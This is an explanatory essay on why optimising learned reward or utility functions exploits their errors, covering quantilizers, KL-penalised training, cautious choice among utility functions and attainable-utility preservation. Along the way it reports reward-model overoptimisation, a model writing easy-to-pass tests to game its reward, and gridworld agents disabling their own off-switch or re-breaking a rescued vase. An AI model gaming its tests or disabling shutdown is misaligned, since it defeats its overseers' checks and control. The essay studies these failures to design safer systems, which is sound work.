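A chatbot trained to get high scores from a reward model may drift towards answers unlike any that raters compared, and nobody has checked whether the reward model scores those answers correctly. Any system that learns preferences in one range of situations and acts on them in another has the same problem.

### How maximising finds the errors

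The argument against simply maximising a learned utility function has four steps.

1. Training data constrain a learned utility function only in the kinds of situation the data cover.
2. Many utility functions agree in those situations and disagree elsewhere.
3. A system that maximises one of these functions searches everywhere for high values, so it tends to pick options where the functions disagree and its own is too generous.
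4. A model of preferences should therefore record where it is reliable, and the system should use that record when it chooses.

Suppose a cleaning robot trains in offices and then works in a hospital. Function A gives one point for each item the robot clears off the floor. Function B gives one point for each piece of rubbish it clears and subtracts ten for each piece of medical equipment it moves. Everything on the office floors is rubbish, so A and B give every action there the same score. One hospital ward has five pieces of rubbish and eight pieces of medical equipment on its floor.

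| Action in the ward | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | 13 | −75 |
| Clear only the rubbish | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

More data from the offices could not have shown which function was right. A preference for simple functions would not have helped either, because A is the simpler of the two, and a robot that learned A will drag away the patients' equipment.

Jessica Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) is an early direct statement of the third step from the AI alignment forums. Taylor points out that a measure which usually tracks a goal often stops tracking it at extreme values. For example, a paperclip factory that makes more paperclips is usually more useful to its owner, but one that makes an extremely large number is probably bad for the owner. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* makes the related point that a powerful agent maximising an imperfect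 measure will in effect search for places where the measure is too high. The name refers to Goodhart's law, a saying from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes another source of error. Developers can usually specify only a rough version of what they want, and training then produces a system that only roughly pursues what they specified. Strong optimisation can exploit either gap. The first gap also arises in human decisions. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the example of educators who care about education but measure test scores, and suggests that such cases make decision theory hard to apply. Under the theory, people should maximise their utility, but the function they can write down is often a proxy for it.

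The harm from maximising a proxy depends on how the proxy differs from the true value. A commenter on *Constructing Goodhart* gives an example in which the true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and limited resources cap x² + y² at 1. If x starts at 0 and y at 0.8, raising x to 0.6 requires no reduction in y and lifts the true value from 0.8 to 1.4. Beyond that point, more x requires less y. Maximising the proxy brings x to 1 and y to 0, so the true value falls to 1, which loses most of the gain but is still slightly better than the starting point.

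*When is Goodhart catastrophic* studies a proxy that equals the true utility plus a random error. The result depends on how common very large errors are. Two people with a combined height of four metres are probably both tall, but if two people have a combined wealth of $2 billion, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. When errors are distributed like wealth and true utilities like height, an enormous score almost certainly comes from an enormous error, so it is little evidence of true utility. When large errors are rare enough, choosing higher scores keeps finding better options. A reviewer objects that the proof treats the error as independent of the true utility, whereas people worry about proxies because they behave differently in different domains. The robot's error is of that kind, since it is zero in every office.

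*AGI will have learnt utility functions*, a forum post from the AI company Conjecture, argues that a planner that pushes its learned utility function too far from the training data will act on noise, so its behaviour will become incoherent and its power will be limited. A commenter replies that maximising a broken utility function is still coherent, and that the system might pursue a bizarre goal very competently. The commenter is right about the robot in the ward, which would clear away the equipment quickly and in a sensible order.

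### What happens when a learned score is pushed too far

According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, the company has to be careful not to optimise the scores of its reward models too much. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much optimisation is too much. To avoid paying people to judge every answer, they used one large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. The large model's score peaked higher when the smaller models were larger or trained on more comparisons.

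This is direct evidence for the third step of the argument, because the researchers could see both the proxy and what it stood for. But it probably understates the problem. A neural network stood in for the human raters, so the experiment couldn't show mistakes that people make consistently. Testing a reward model on ordinary comparisons is also unlikely to reveal the problem, because the model could judge 99 pairs in 100 correctly and still give its highest score to gibberish.

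More recent experiments involve agents that take several steps. In a 2025 study by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Training on the final result can teach such a model to write tests that are easy to pass. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the study found that MONA, which rewards each step separately and includes an overseer's approval in the reward, can avoid this multi-step cheating. But MONA doesn't correct the overseer's mistakes, so a single step that looks better than it is can still get a high score.

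Tests on weaker systems may also miss the worst failures. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes errors by when they appear. Some appear as soon as anyone selects for a noisy score. Others appear only when selection reaches unusual situations, or when something inside or outside the system actively exploits the score. Errors caused by such exploitation may stay hidden until the optimisation is powerful.

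### Sampling from a trusted distribution

In 2015 Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, proposed the quantilizer, a system that chooses good options without seeking the best. It has a utility function and a trusted probability distribution D over actions, such as how often a competent person would take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by utility, keeps the top fraction q of D, and picks at random from what remains. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser limited to actions with nonzero probability under D.

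Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution can raise the probability of an action by a factor of at most 1/q. If Q(a) is the chance that the quantilizer picks action a, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any harm that the utility function leaves out, measured so that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

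The designer needs to know only that D seldom leads to harm, not which actions are harmful. According to *Embedded Agency*, this allows safety "without trusting *any* individual action". Similarly, someone who picks an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple will probably get a good one.

Suppose an AI system trades for a pension fund, its utility function is profit, and D describes what the fund's human traders do.

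| Action | How often traders choose it | Profit | Harm left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Make a sound trade | 30% | 3 | 0 |
| Make an excellent trade | 9.9% | 5 | 0 |
| Crash the market and profit from it | 0.1% | 105 | 200 |

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps only the last two actions. It makes an excellent trade 99% of the time and crashes the market 1% of the time, ten times as often as the human traders do.

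| Policy | Expected profit | Expected harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the traders | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| Maximiser | 105 | 200 | −95 |

The 0.1-quantilizer does best here only because a crash isn't too harmful. If a crash did 2,000 units of harm, imitation would score 0.1 and the 0.1-quantilizer would score −14. The bound allows the quantilizer up to ten times the traders' risk, which can be unacceptable if their risk is already serious. Choosing q therefore requires some idea of how dangerous D already is.

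The bound also weakens when the system makes many decisions. Suppose a trade is harmful only if the fund makes it three days in a row, and traders make it one day in a hundred. The chance that they make it on three given days is one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses afresh each day with q = 0.1 could make the trade one day in ten, which would raise that chance to one in a thousand. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Applying the method to whole plans avoids this compounding, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

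How to obtain such a distribution is an open question. Recordings of human behaviour are an obvious source, but a very accurate model of one trader might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the agent no better action to choose. A broader distribution gives the agent more options but also more ways to go wrong. The distribution also has to rule out delegation, because an agent that aims only for a good enough result might get one by building a maximiser. MIRI observes that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its trusted distribution.

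In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) identifies another limit, which is that the utility function may leave out benefits as well as harms. Suppose the traders' actions have no net hidden effect on average, but each can have a hidden benefit of up to 1. In the worst case, the 90% of actions that the 0.1-quantilizer discards all have a hidden benefit of 1. The remaining 10% must then have an average hidden effect of −9 for the overall average to be zero. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large and hidden harms can't, either imitation or maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If both can be arbitrarily large, only imitation has any guarantee.

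Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. In each task, the system's score measured something different from what the designer wanted.

| Task | Score the system received | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car to a finish line | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
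| Make a one-legged robot hop | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Play pinball without trapping the ball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

Quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks by the designer's standard. But imitation matched or beat most of the quantilizers, so the experiments give only weak evidence that picking from the top of the human distribution is better than copying all of it. The results also don't follow the theory closely. Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, but the clearest success was on the hopping task. Carey suggests that learning from a limited number of recordings adds errors that the theory ignores.

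Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. A program that picks the best of ten answers outputs any given answer at most ten times as often as the original model does, because that answer must first appear among the ten. In this respect best-of-10 is as safe as a 0.1-quantilizer, and developers can use it without listing every possible answer.

### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Chatbot developers usually take a different approach. They keep a copy of the chatbot from before reinforcement learning, use it as a reference policy, and penalise the new policy for giving answers with very different probabilities. If π(x) is the chance that the new policy gives answer x, and π₀(x) is the reference policy's chance, the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

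KL(π, π₀) = sum over x of π(x) · ln( π(x)/π₀(x) )

The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training then aims to maximise

J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π, π₀)

where β fixes how much reward the developer will give up to stay close to the reference. The best policy takes each reference probability, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

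π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerators. To see why π* is best, solve its formula for the reward, which gives r(x) = β · ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β · ln Z. Putting this into J and collecting terms leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is largest when π equals π*, because only then is the divergence from π* zero. The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as evidence about which answers are good.

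Take two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, a reference policy that gives each half the time, and β = 1.

| Policy | Average reward | Divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first answer | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| First answer 73% of the time | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Always the second answer | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The mixture scores highest under J, but no utility function over answers could rank it above both answers, because its expected utility lies between theirs. The independence axiom also forbids this ranking. If the first answer is at least as good as the second, mixing each with the first answer can't reverse the order, so the first answer alone must be at least as good as the mixture. A developer who trains on J is therefore rewarding behaviour that is irrational when von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is applied to answers. J gives every policy a number, but that number isn't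 an average over the answers the policy gives.

A large enough error in the reward model can outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 20 while every other answer gets 0. With β = 1, the best policy under the penalty gives that answer 99.8% of the time, because the reward multiplies the answer's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million. A 0.1-quantilizer with the same reference would give it at most once in 100,000 times. If the developer caps rewards at 5, the penalised policy gives the answer only about 0.015% of the time.

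The effect of the penalty also depends on the pattern of errors. If true utility and error follow independent bell curves under the reference policy, the penalised policy raises average true utility above the reference policy's by the variance of true utility divided by β. If rare answers can have enormous errors, a policy can get a very high score by giving them slightly more often, with almost no penalty and no real improvement. A low divergence is therefore only weak evidence that a chatbot is still safe.

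### Choosing cautiously among several utility functions

A system can also keep every utility function that fits the training data and choose actions cautiously given all of them. Under a worst-case rule, it scores each action by the lowest value that any of these functions assigns to it, then picks the action with the highest score. In the hospital ward, clearing everything scores −75, clearing only the rubbish scores 5 and doing nothing scores 0, so the robot clears only the rubbish. In the offices the two functions agree, so under the same rule the robot clears the floor completely.

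A unanimity rule compares each action with a safe default and forbids it if any function ranks it below the default. It forbids clearing everything, because B ranks that below doing nothing. Philosophers use a similar rule to model people who can't compare two options. Unlike the worst-case rule, unanimity doesn't require the functions to have a common scale, which helps when nobody knows how to compare A's points with B's. But the default has to be safe, and standing still could be dangerous for a robot that is blocking an emergency exit.

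Both rules depend on which functions are in the set. If B is missing, neither rule protects the equipment. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart* argues that the set need not contain people's exact preferences, as long as, for every plan people would veto, some function in the set also rules it out. The set can also be too large. If it includes a function that gives −1 for every item cleared, the robot does nothing in any building. Carey makes the general point that if the unstated part of the designer's wishes could be anything, no strategy can guarantee good results.

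A quantilizer is a worst-case rule of this kind. Its set contains every way of subtracting hidden harm from the stated utility that keeps the trusted distribution's expected harm below some limit. Across these possibilities, a quantilizer with a suitable q has the best guaranteed result. The human demonstrations limit the set by excluding any hidden harm that people's ordinary behaviour would often cause. The pessimistic reward model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which judged each answer by the 1st percentile of its possible scores, is milder because it ignores the worst 1% of the range, so one extreme possibility can't rule out an answer.

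### Whether ordinary uncertainty is enough

Defenders of expected utility reply that the robot's mistake was to ignore its uncertainty. If it gives A and B equal probability, clearing everything has an expected utility of −31 and clearing the rubbish has an expected utility of 5, so an ordinary maximiser leaves the equipment alone without any special rule. Stuart Armstrong has argued for this approach to Goodhart's law, and *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* advises designers to put all their information and uncertainty into the utility function before giving up on maximising it.

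The reply is correct about this case, but the result depends on the probabilities. If the robot is 95% sure of A, clearing everything has an expected utility of 0.95 × 13 − 0.05 × 75 = 8.6, which is more than 5. The robot therefore clears the equipment despite a 5% chance that doing so is terrible. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart* describes this as a hypothesis being "out-voted". In the worst case, a function with less than half the probability can get the lowest value it allows, if the others gain enough. The post notes that functions which fit the same data usually have a lot in common, so the worst case is less likely than it sounds.

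To be cautious, an uncertain agent must also believe that unfamiliar changes are more likely to be bad than good, or that large losses matter more than equally large gains. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows its proxy may be wrong but thinks errors in either direction are equally likely. The possible errors cancel out on average, so the agent maximises the proxy as if there were no error. If the robot thinks that moving a drip stand is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, the expected value is zero, and it has no reason to leave the stand alone.

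Armstrong's own examples include such a belief. Suppose a factory has 100 units of material and is equally unsure whether people want paperclips or staples. If every unit is worth 1, making only paperclips has an expected value of 50, and so does an even split, so the uncertainty gives the factory no reason to make both. If instead the value is the square root of the amount, making only paperclips is worth 5 on average and an even split is worth about 7.1. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, a maximiser that makes assumptions of this kind tries to raise every variable people might care about, even when some take a lot of resources to raise. Diminishing returns seem a reasonable assumption about human welfare, since a life with plenty of food and no friends is not a good one, but the maximiser's caution depends on someone getting that assumption right.

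The robot could also ask a nurse. If it is 95% sure of A and the nurse can tell it the truth, asking raises its expected utility to 0.95 × 13 + 0.05 × 5 = 12.6, so it should ask as long as the interruption lowers utility by less than 4 points. One commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart* expects this to prevent most disasters, because the system would ask about any plan that rates very badly under at least one plausible utility function. The post's author replies that questions eventually stop helping, either because asking becomes too burdensome or because people can't judge the options, and the system then maximises under whatever uncertainty is left. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot in the assistance game must model its uncertainty to stay under the supervision of someone who makes mistakes. A reward model that outputs a single number doesn't represent that uncertainty.

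Correcting scores that have been too high in the past is not enough either. If options with predicted values above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a well-calibrated system will learn to lower such predictions. But it can't learn this correction for the situations that matter here, because it has hardly ever encountered them.

*AISC team report* finds that maximising expected utility is always best for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function, but that the result can be very sensitive to the agent's initial beliefs. The real disagreement seems to be about whether to trust those probabilities, since the standard theory can justify any amount of caution if they are chosen suitably. Quantilizers and worst-case rules are for designers who don't trust them, and require a trusted distribution or a well-chosen set of utility functions instead. For a system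 that imitates people, recordings of what people do may be easier to get than accurate probabilities for every possible account of what they value, but neither is readily available for a system that does things nobody has done before.

### The cost of caution

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers making systems optimise less strongly, on the theory that cheating takes more optimisation to discover than the intended behaviour does. It rejects this as a practical safety measure because limiting optimisation everywhere also makes a system worse at planning and carrying out legitimate tasks, and the predicted loss of performance is too large.

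A quantilizer's caution also limits how often it proposes unusually good actions. With q = 0.1, it is about as selective as someone who picks the best of ten ordinary suggestions. If a chemist would think of a certain drug once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer will propose it at most once in a hundred million, however good the drug is. Lowering q raises that limit but weakens the protection against harmful actions by the same factor. A company competing with less cautious rivals therefore has a reason to lower q.

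The objection has less force against systems that are cautious only where they lack information. The worst-case robot gives up nothing in the offices. In the ward it gives up 8 points if A is right, and saves 80 if B is right. A program that plays a video game can likewise maximise its score to a superhuman level without harm, as long as it can't act outside the game and the score always reflects what its designers want. But a system can only be selectively cautious if it recognises unfamiliar situations, and a robot that has only ever seen rubbish on the floor may not notice that a drip stand isn't rubbish.

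## Combining welfare with attainable-utility preservation

The cleaning robot had no data about drip stands, so its learned utility function did not protect them. It might still be able to predict that throwing one away would leave it less able to do other jobs later, such as bringing equipment to a bedside. Attainable-utility preservation (AUP) relies on such predictions. The designers keep their main objective and subtract a penalty for actions that change how well the system could pursue a set of other goals.

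Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed the method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They expect designers to get objectives wrong at first and correct them after seeing the results. A correction comes too late if the system has already broken something irreplaceable. The designers can't yet say what the right objective is, but breaking a machine makes many objectives harder to achieve, probably including the right one.

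### How the penalty works

Suppose an AI system plans flood protection for a river valley, and its main objective is the residents' welfare. It can wait or build one of four dams: a small one (modest), a medium one (middling), a large one (large), or a small one in a bad place (clumsy). The calculation has six steps.

1. The designers choose auxiliary goals. Here these are growing wheat, moving goods by boat and generating electricity.
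2. For each goal i and action a, the system estimates the attainable value Qᵢ(s, a). This is the highest total reward it could expect for that goal if it took action a in situation s and then devoted itself entirely to the goal.
3. It makes the same estimate for doing nothing, written ∅.
4. It adds up the differences, ignoring their signs:

   Penalty(s, a) = sum over the goals of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

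5. It divides by a scaling term, because the units of the auxiliary goals are arbitrary. The designers can use the penalty for some mild action, or the total attainable value of all the goals after doing nothing.
6. It subtracts the result from the main reward R:

   R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The penalty weight λ sets how much of the main objective the system will give up to avoid one unit of scaled penalty. Suppose the mild action in the valley is closing a farm road for a season. This lowers the attainable value for wheat by 5 and affects nothing else, so the scaling term is 5.

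| | Wheat | Boats | Electricity | Total change | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 46 | 27 | 23 | 10 | 2 |
| Middling | 35 | 20 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 5.5 |
| Large | 30 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 8 |
| Clumsy | 33 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 5 |

The large dam floods wheat fields and blocks boats, which lowers one of the values by 20 and another by 15. It also raises the value for electricity by 5, which adds to the penalty just as a fall of 5 would.

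### How λ decides which dam to build

Now add each option's welfare and compute welfare − λ × penalty for three values of λ.

| | Welfare | Penalty | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Modest | 6 | 2 | 5 | **4** | −2 |
| Middling | 7 | 5.5 | 4.25 | 1.5 | −15 |
| Large | 10 | 8 | **6** | 2 | −22 |
| Clumsy | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | −15 |

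The large dam scores higher than the small one when 10 − 8λ > 6 − 2λ, which is when λ is below 2/3. The small dam scores higher than waiting when 6 − 2λ > 0, which is when λ is below 3. The system therefore builds the large dam if λ is below 2/3, builds the small one if λ is between 2/3 and 3, and waits if λ is above 3.

Clumsy never gets the highest score, because modest has more welfare and a smaller penalty. Middling never does either, although no other option matches its welfare with a penalty as small. An even chance of modest or large has an average welfare of 8 and an average penalty of 5, both better than middling's. The score of that lottery is halfway between the scores of modest and large, so at least one of them scores higher than middling whatever λ is. Residents who want more protection than the small dam gives, but can't accept the large one, might reasonably choose middling,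 yet a system that maximises this score will never build it.

### Testing the baseline in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, simple simulated rooms divided into squares. In most of them, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. In each, it could cause one side effect that its reward did not account for. The five side effects were wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a vase it had rescued back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The researchers generated 30 auxiliary goals by giving each state a random reward. They also tested versions of AUP with one part changed and relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises losing the ability to reach other states.

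| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compares with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Compares with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalises only decreases | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Doesn't plan ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
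| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The failures show how an agent can exploit a badly chosen baseline. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it treats every natural change as damage, so it stops the pallet. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it is penalized for as long as a rescued vase survives, so it collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Full AUP uses a stepwise baseline, which compares acting now with doing nothing now. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has no reason to destroy it.

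The stepwise baseline can underestimate effects that take time. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays switched on, and each step's reward counts 99.6% as much as the one before. Staying on forever is worth 250 points. If the agent compares disabling the off-switch now with waiting one step, the difference is only 1 point, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. The full version avoids this by predicting several steps ahead, to a time when inaction would have led to shutdown. The size of the penalty then depends on how far ahead the agent can predict. A stepwise baseline also gives the agent no reason to repair past damage, since the damaged world becomes the new baseline.

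These results support the stepwise baseline and the penalty on increases more than they support the auxiliary goals themselves. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it had the same two features. More surprisingly, they found that five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate level. They attribute this to correlation between goals, since an action that ruins the agent's prospects for one goal usually ruins them for many others. A flooded field, for instance, is useless for growing wheat, grazing sheep or playing football.

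### From gridworlds to SafeLife

The gridworlds had only dozens of states. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) thought AUP needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments. Their SafeLife game is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid come to life or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. It can also easily destroy green patterns, which don't affect its reward.

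In this game, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) replaced the many random goals with a single learned one. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. A second network learned over a million steps how well the agent could pursue this goal, and the agent then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps. The researchers raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty became severe.

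| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

Agents with a simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting grid, did less damage in some of the tasks but earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing, they usually earned nothing. AUP is more flexible because it barely penalises changes the agent can easily reverse, such as moving a crate it could move back.

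The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a second set of runs on the first task, with the same settings but different randomly generated levels, AUP left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. More auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife using more than two worked poorly, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They also tested the agents on the same levels used for training, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would behave in new situations. The game's designers had decided in advance that green cells were what mattered, and a real environment such as a river valley has no equivalent to count. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) points out how hard it is to define a measure of side effects that applies to many settings.

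### In what sense the mixture lacks a utility scale

The AUP reward assigns one number to each combination of situation and action, so an agent can maximise the expected total over time. Turner and colleagues prove that a standard learning method works on this reward. An agent that maximises this total satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms if outcomes are whole histories of situations and actions, so the mixture has a utility function in much the same thin sense as the broken thermostat.

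The combined score does not rank the ways the valley could turn out, because it also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a landslide is about to block the river and create exactly the lake that the large dam would create. Doing nothing would then lead to the same attainable values as building the dam, so the dam's penalty falls from 8 to 0. The dam leaves the valley with the same lake whether or not a landslide is coming, but its score differs. We could add what would have happened otherwise to the description of the outcome, as we added manners to the polite guest's cake. A utility function would then fit, but its outcomes would no longer be just states of the valley.

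The penalty also depends on what the system can do. A system that can't operate boats has an attainable value of 0 for boats whatever it builds, so the penalties for modest, middling, large and clumsy fall to 1.4, 3.5, 5 and 3.8. With λ = 1, large now scores 5 and modest scores 4.6. This system therefore builds the large dam, although the more versatile one built the small dam for the same residents on the same river. Designers would get the same result by leaving boats off the list of auxiliary goals.

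Changing the scaling term changes the effect of a given λ. If the designers divide by the total attainable value after doing nothing, which is 100, every penalty becomes 20 times smaller. The system then switches from large to modest at λ = 13.3 instead of 2/3, and from modest to waiting at λ = 60 instead of 3. The units of the main objective also matter. Turner and colleagues prove that if designers multiply the main reward by some number, they must multiply λ by the same number to keep the behaviour unchanged. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal square ended the episode, so the agent lost all its attainable value and incurred a scaled penalty of 1. Reaching the goal was therefore worth 1 − λ, and agents with λ above 1 never went there. If the goal had been worth 10, the cut-off would have been λ = 10.

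After all these choices are made, λ still has to be set. Large is better than modest by 4 units of welfare but worse by 6 units of penalty, and neither set of numbers gives an exchange rate between the two units. The same problem arose when Ann and Ben added up their utilities for cities, and impossibility theorems extend it to other sets of objectives.

Turner and colleagues suggest making λ less arbitrary by interpreting it, loosely, as how far the designers think the main objective may be wrong. Suppose that in past projects, each unit of penalty came with 1.5 units of harm that the welfare measure had missed. Setting λ to 1.5 would then just correct the welfare estimate, and both terms would be on one scale. This seems the best defence of the mixture, but it requires records of hidden harm from comparable projects, and AUP is meant for situations in which nobody has such records. It also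 doesn't help designers who want to keep options open as an end in itself. They have to decide how much welfare the residents should give up for that, and they can't derive the answer from measurements of past harm.

### Setting λ by trial or by feedback

Designers could start with a very large λ and lower it until the system does something useful. Turner and colleagues think this would reduce the risk of deploying a system that isn't cautious enough. In the valley, the system would do nothing until λ fell below 3 and then propose the small dam, and the designers could stop there. But this procedure first selects whichever option has the most welfare per unit of penalty, however little it achieves. If the system could also clear one blocked drain, with a welfare of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.01, it would propose that first, once λ fell below 10. The designers would still have to judge when the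 system was doing enough.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, criticise AUP for offering no principled way to choose λ, and let feedback adjust it instead. Their method replaces the attainable values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and for a cautious baseline action. After each decision, the program observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

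new λ = old λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η controls the size of each adjustment. If α and η are both 0.1, a harmless decision lowers λ by 0.01 and a fully harmful one raises it by 0.09. These changes cancel out when one decision in ten is fully harmful and the rest are harmless.

This works because a large enough λ always makes the system choose the baseline. Overman and Bayati show that the threshold is the highest ratio of extra utility to penalty among the options, which in the valley is 6/2 = 3. They then prove that the average loss over n decisions is at most

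α + (1/n) · ( (threshold − starting λ)/η + 1 )

With a threshold of 3, a starting λ of 0 and η = 0.1, this allows an extra 0.31 after 100 decisions, which is a weak guarantee, but only 0.0031 after 10,000 decisions.

The test environment was MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games with ethical choices. A language model rated how useful each choice was, five smaller models acted as overseers, and the baseline was the choice with the fewest ethical violations. The results below come from ten 100-step runs of one game.

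| Policy | Violation rate | Highest λ reached | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the baseline | 0% | | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | | 54.0 |

The rates came close to their targets, and the loosest target did not reduce reward. But the method needs someone to recognise harm soon after it happens, whereas AUP was supposed to protect things that designers had failed to list. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A valley, for example, could hardly accept losing ten dams in a hundred while λ settles. Designers now choose α instead of λ, which is also a judgement about how much harm is worth accepting for the main objective.

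Other recent work keeps the original form and lets the designer choose the weight. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores an action by its expected outcome minus β times the rate at which it does harm compared with a reference action. Its example is surgery that leaves some early-stage patients worse off than a less invasive treatment would. In this example, both terms concern what happens to patients, so a doctor could at least ask them how they would trade one against the other. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead makes a version of AUP one of five ranked objectives.

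### Penalising improvements

AUP penalises good changes as well as bad ones. The large dam's penalty includes 5 points for making electricity easier to generate, which most residents would welcome. A system that cleaned up a polluted river could receive as large a penalty as one that polluted it. This is a serious drawback when the main objective is human welfare, because much of what improves people's lives also increases what anyone in their position could achieve.

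Turner and colleagues penalize increases in an agent's ability to achieve goals because of the off-switch. An agent can achieve almost any goal better if it stays on than if it is shut down, so an agent penalized only for decreases could disable the switch without penalty, as it did in the gridworld. More generally, penalizing increases discourages a system from gathering power that it might later misuse. Turner and colleagues also don't want the agent to seek shutdown, which the penalty on decreases discourages.

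The reply justifies penalising increases in the system's own abilities but not in the residents' abilities. AUP can't distinguish the two because it measures only what the system could achieve. This problem doesn't appear in the original gridworld setting, where an agent that wedges a crate in a corner makes it equally useless to itself and to everyone else.

### Whose options should count

An action can reduce people's options without reducing the system's own. Suppose the system locks the residents out of the dam's control room. It can still grow wheat, move boats and generate electricity as well as before, so its penalty is zero, but the residents have lost control of their river. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) criticizes AUP more generally for measuring what an action forecloses from the agent's perspective instead of what people are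 capable of.

Turner later proposed a condition about people, which he calls non-obstruction. A system is non-obstructive for a set of goals that people might turn out to have if, for each goal, people pursuing it would do at least as well with the system switched on as with it off. Locking the control room would fail this test. The condition also needs no λ, because it doesn't involve trading one goal against another.

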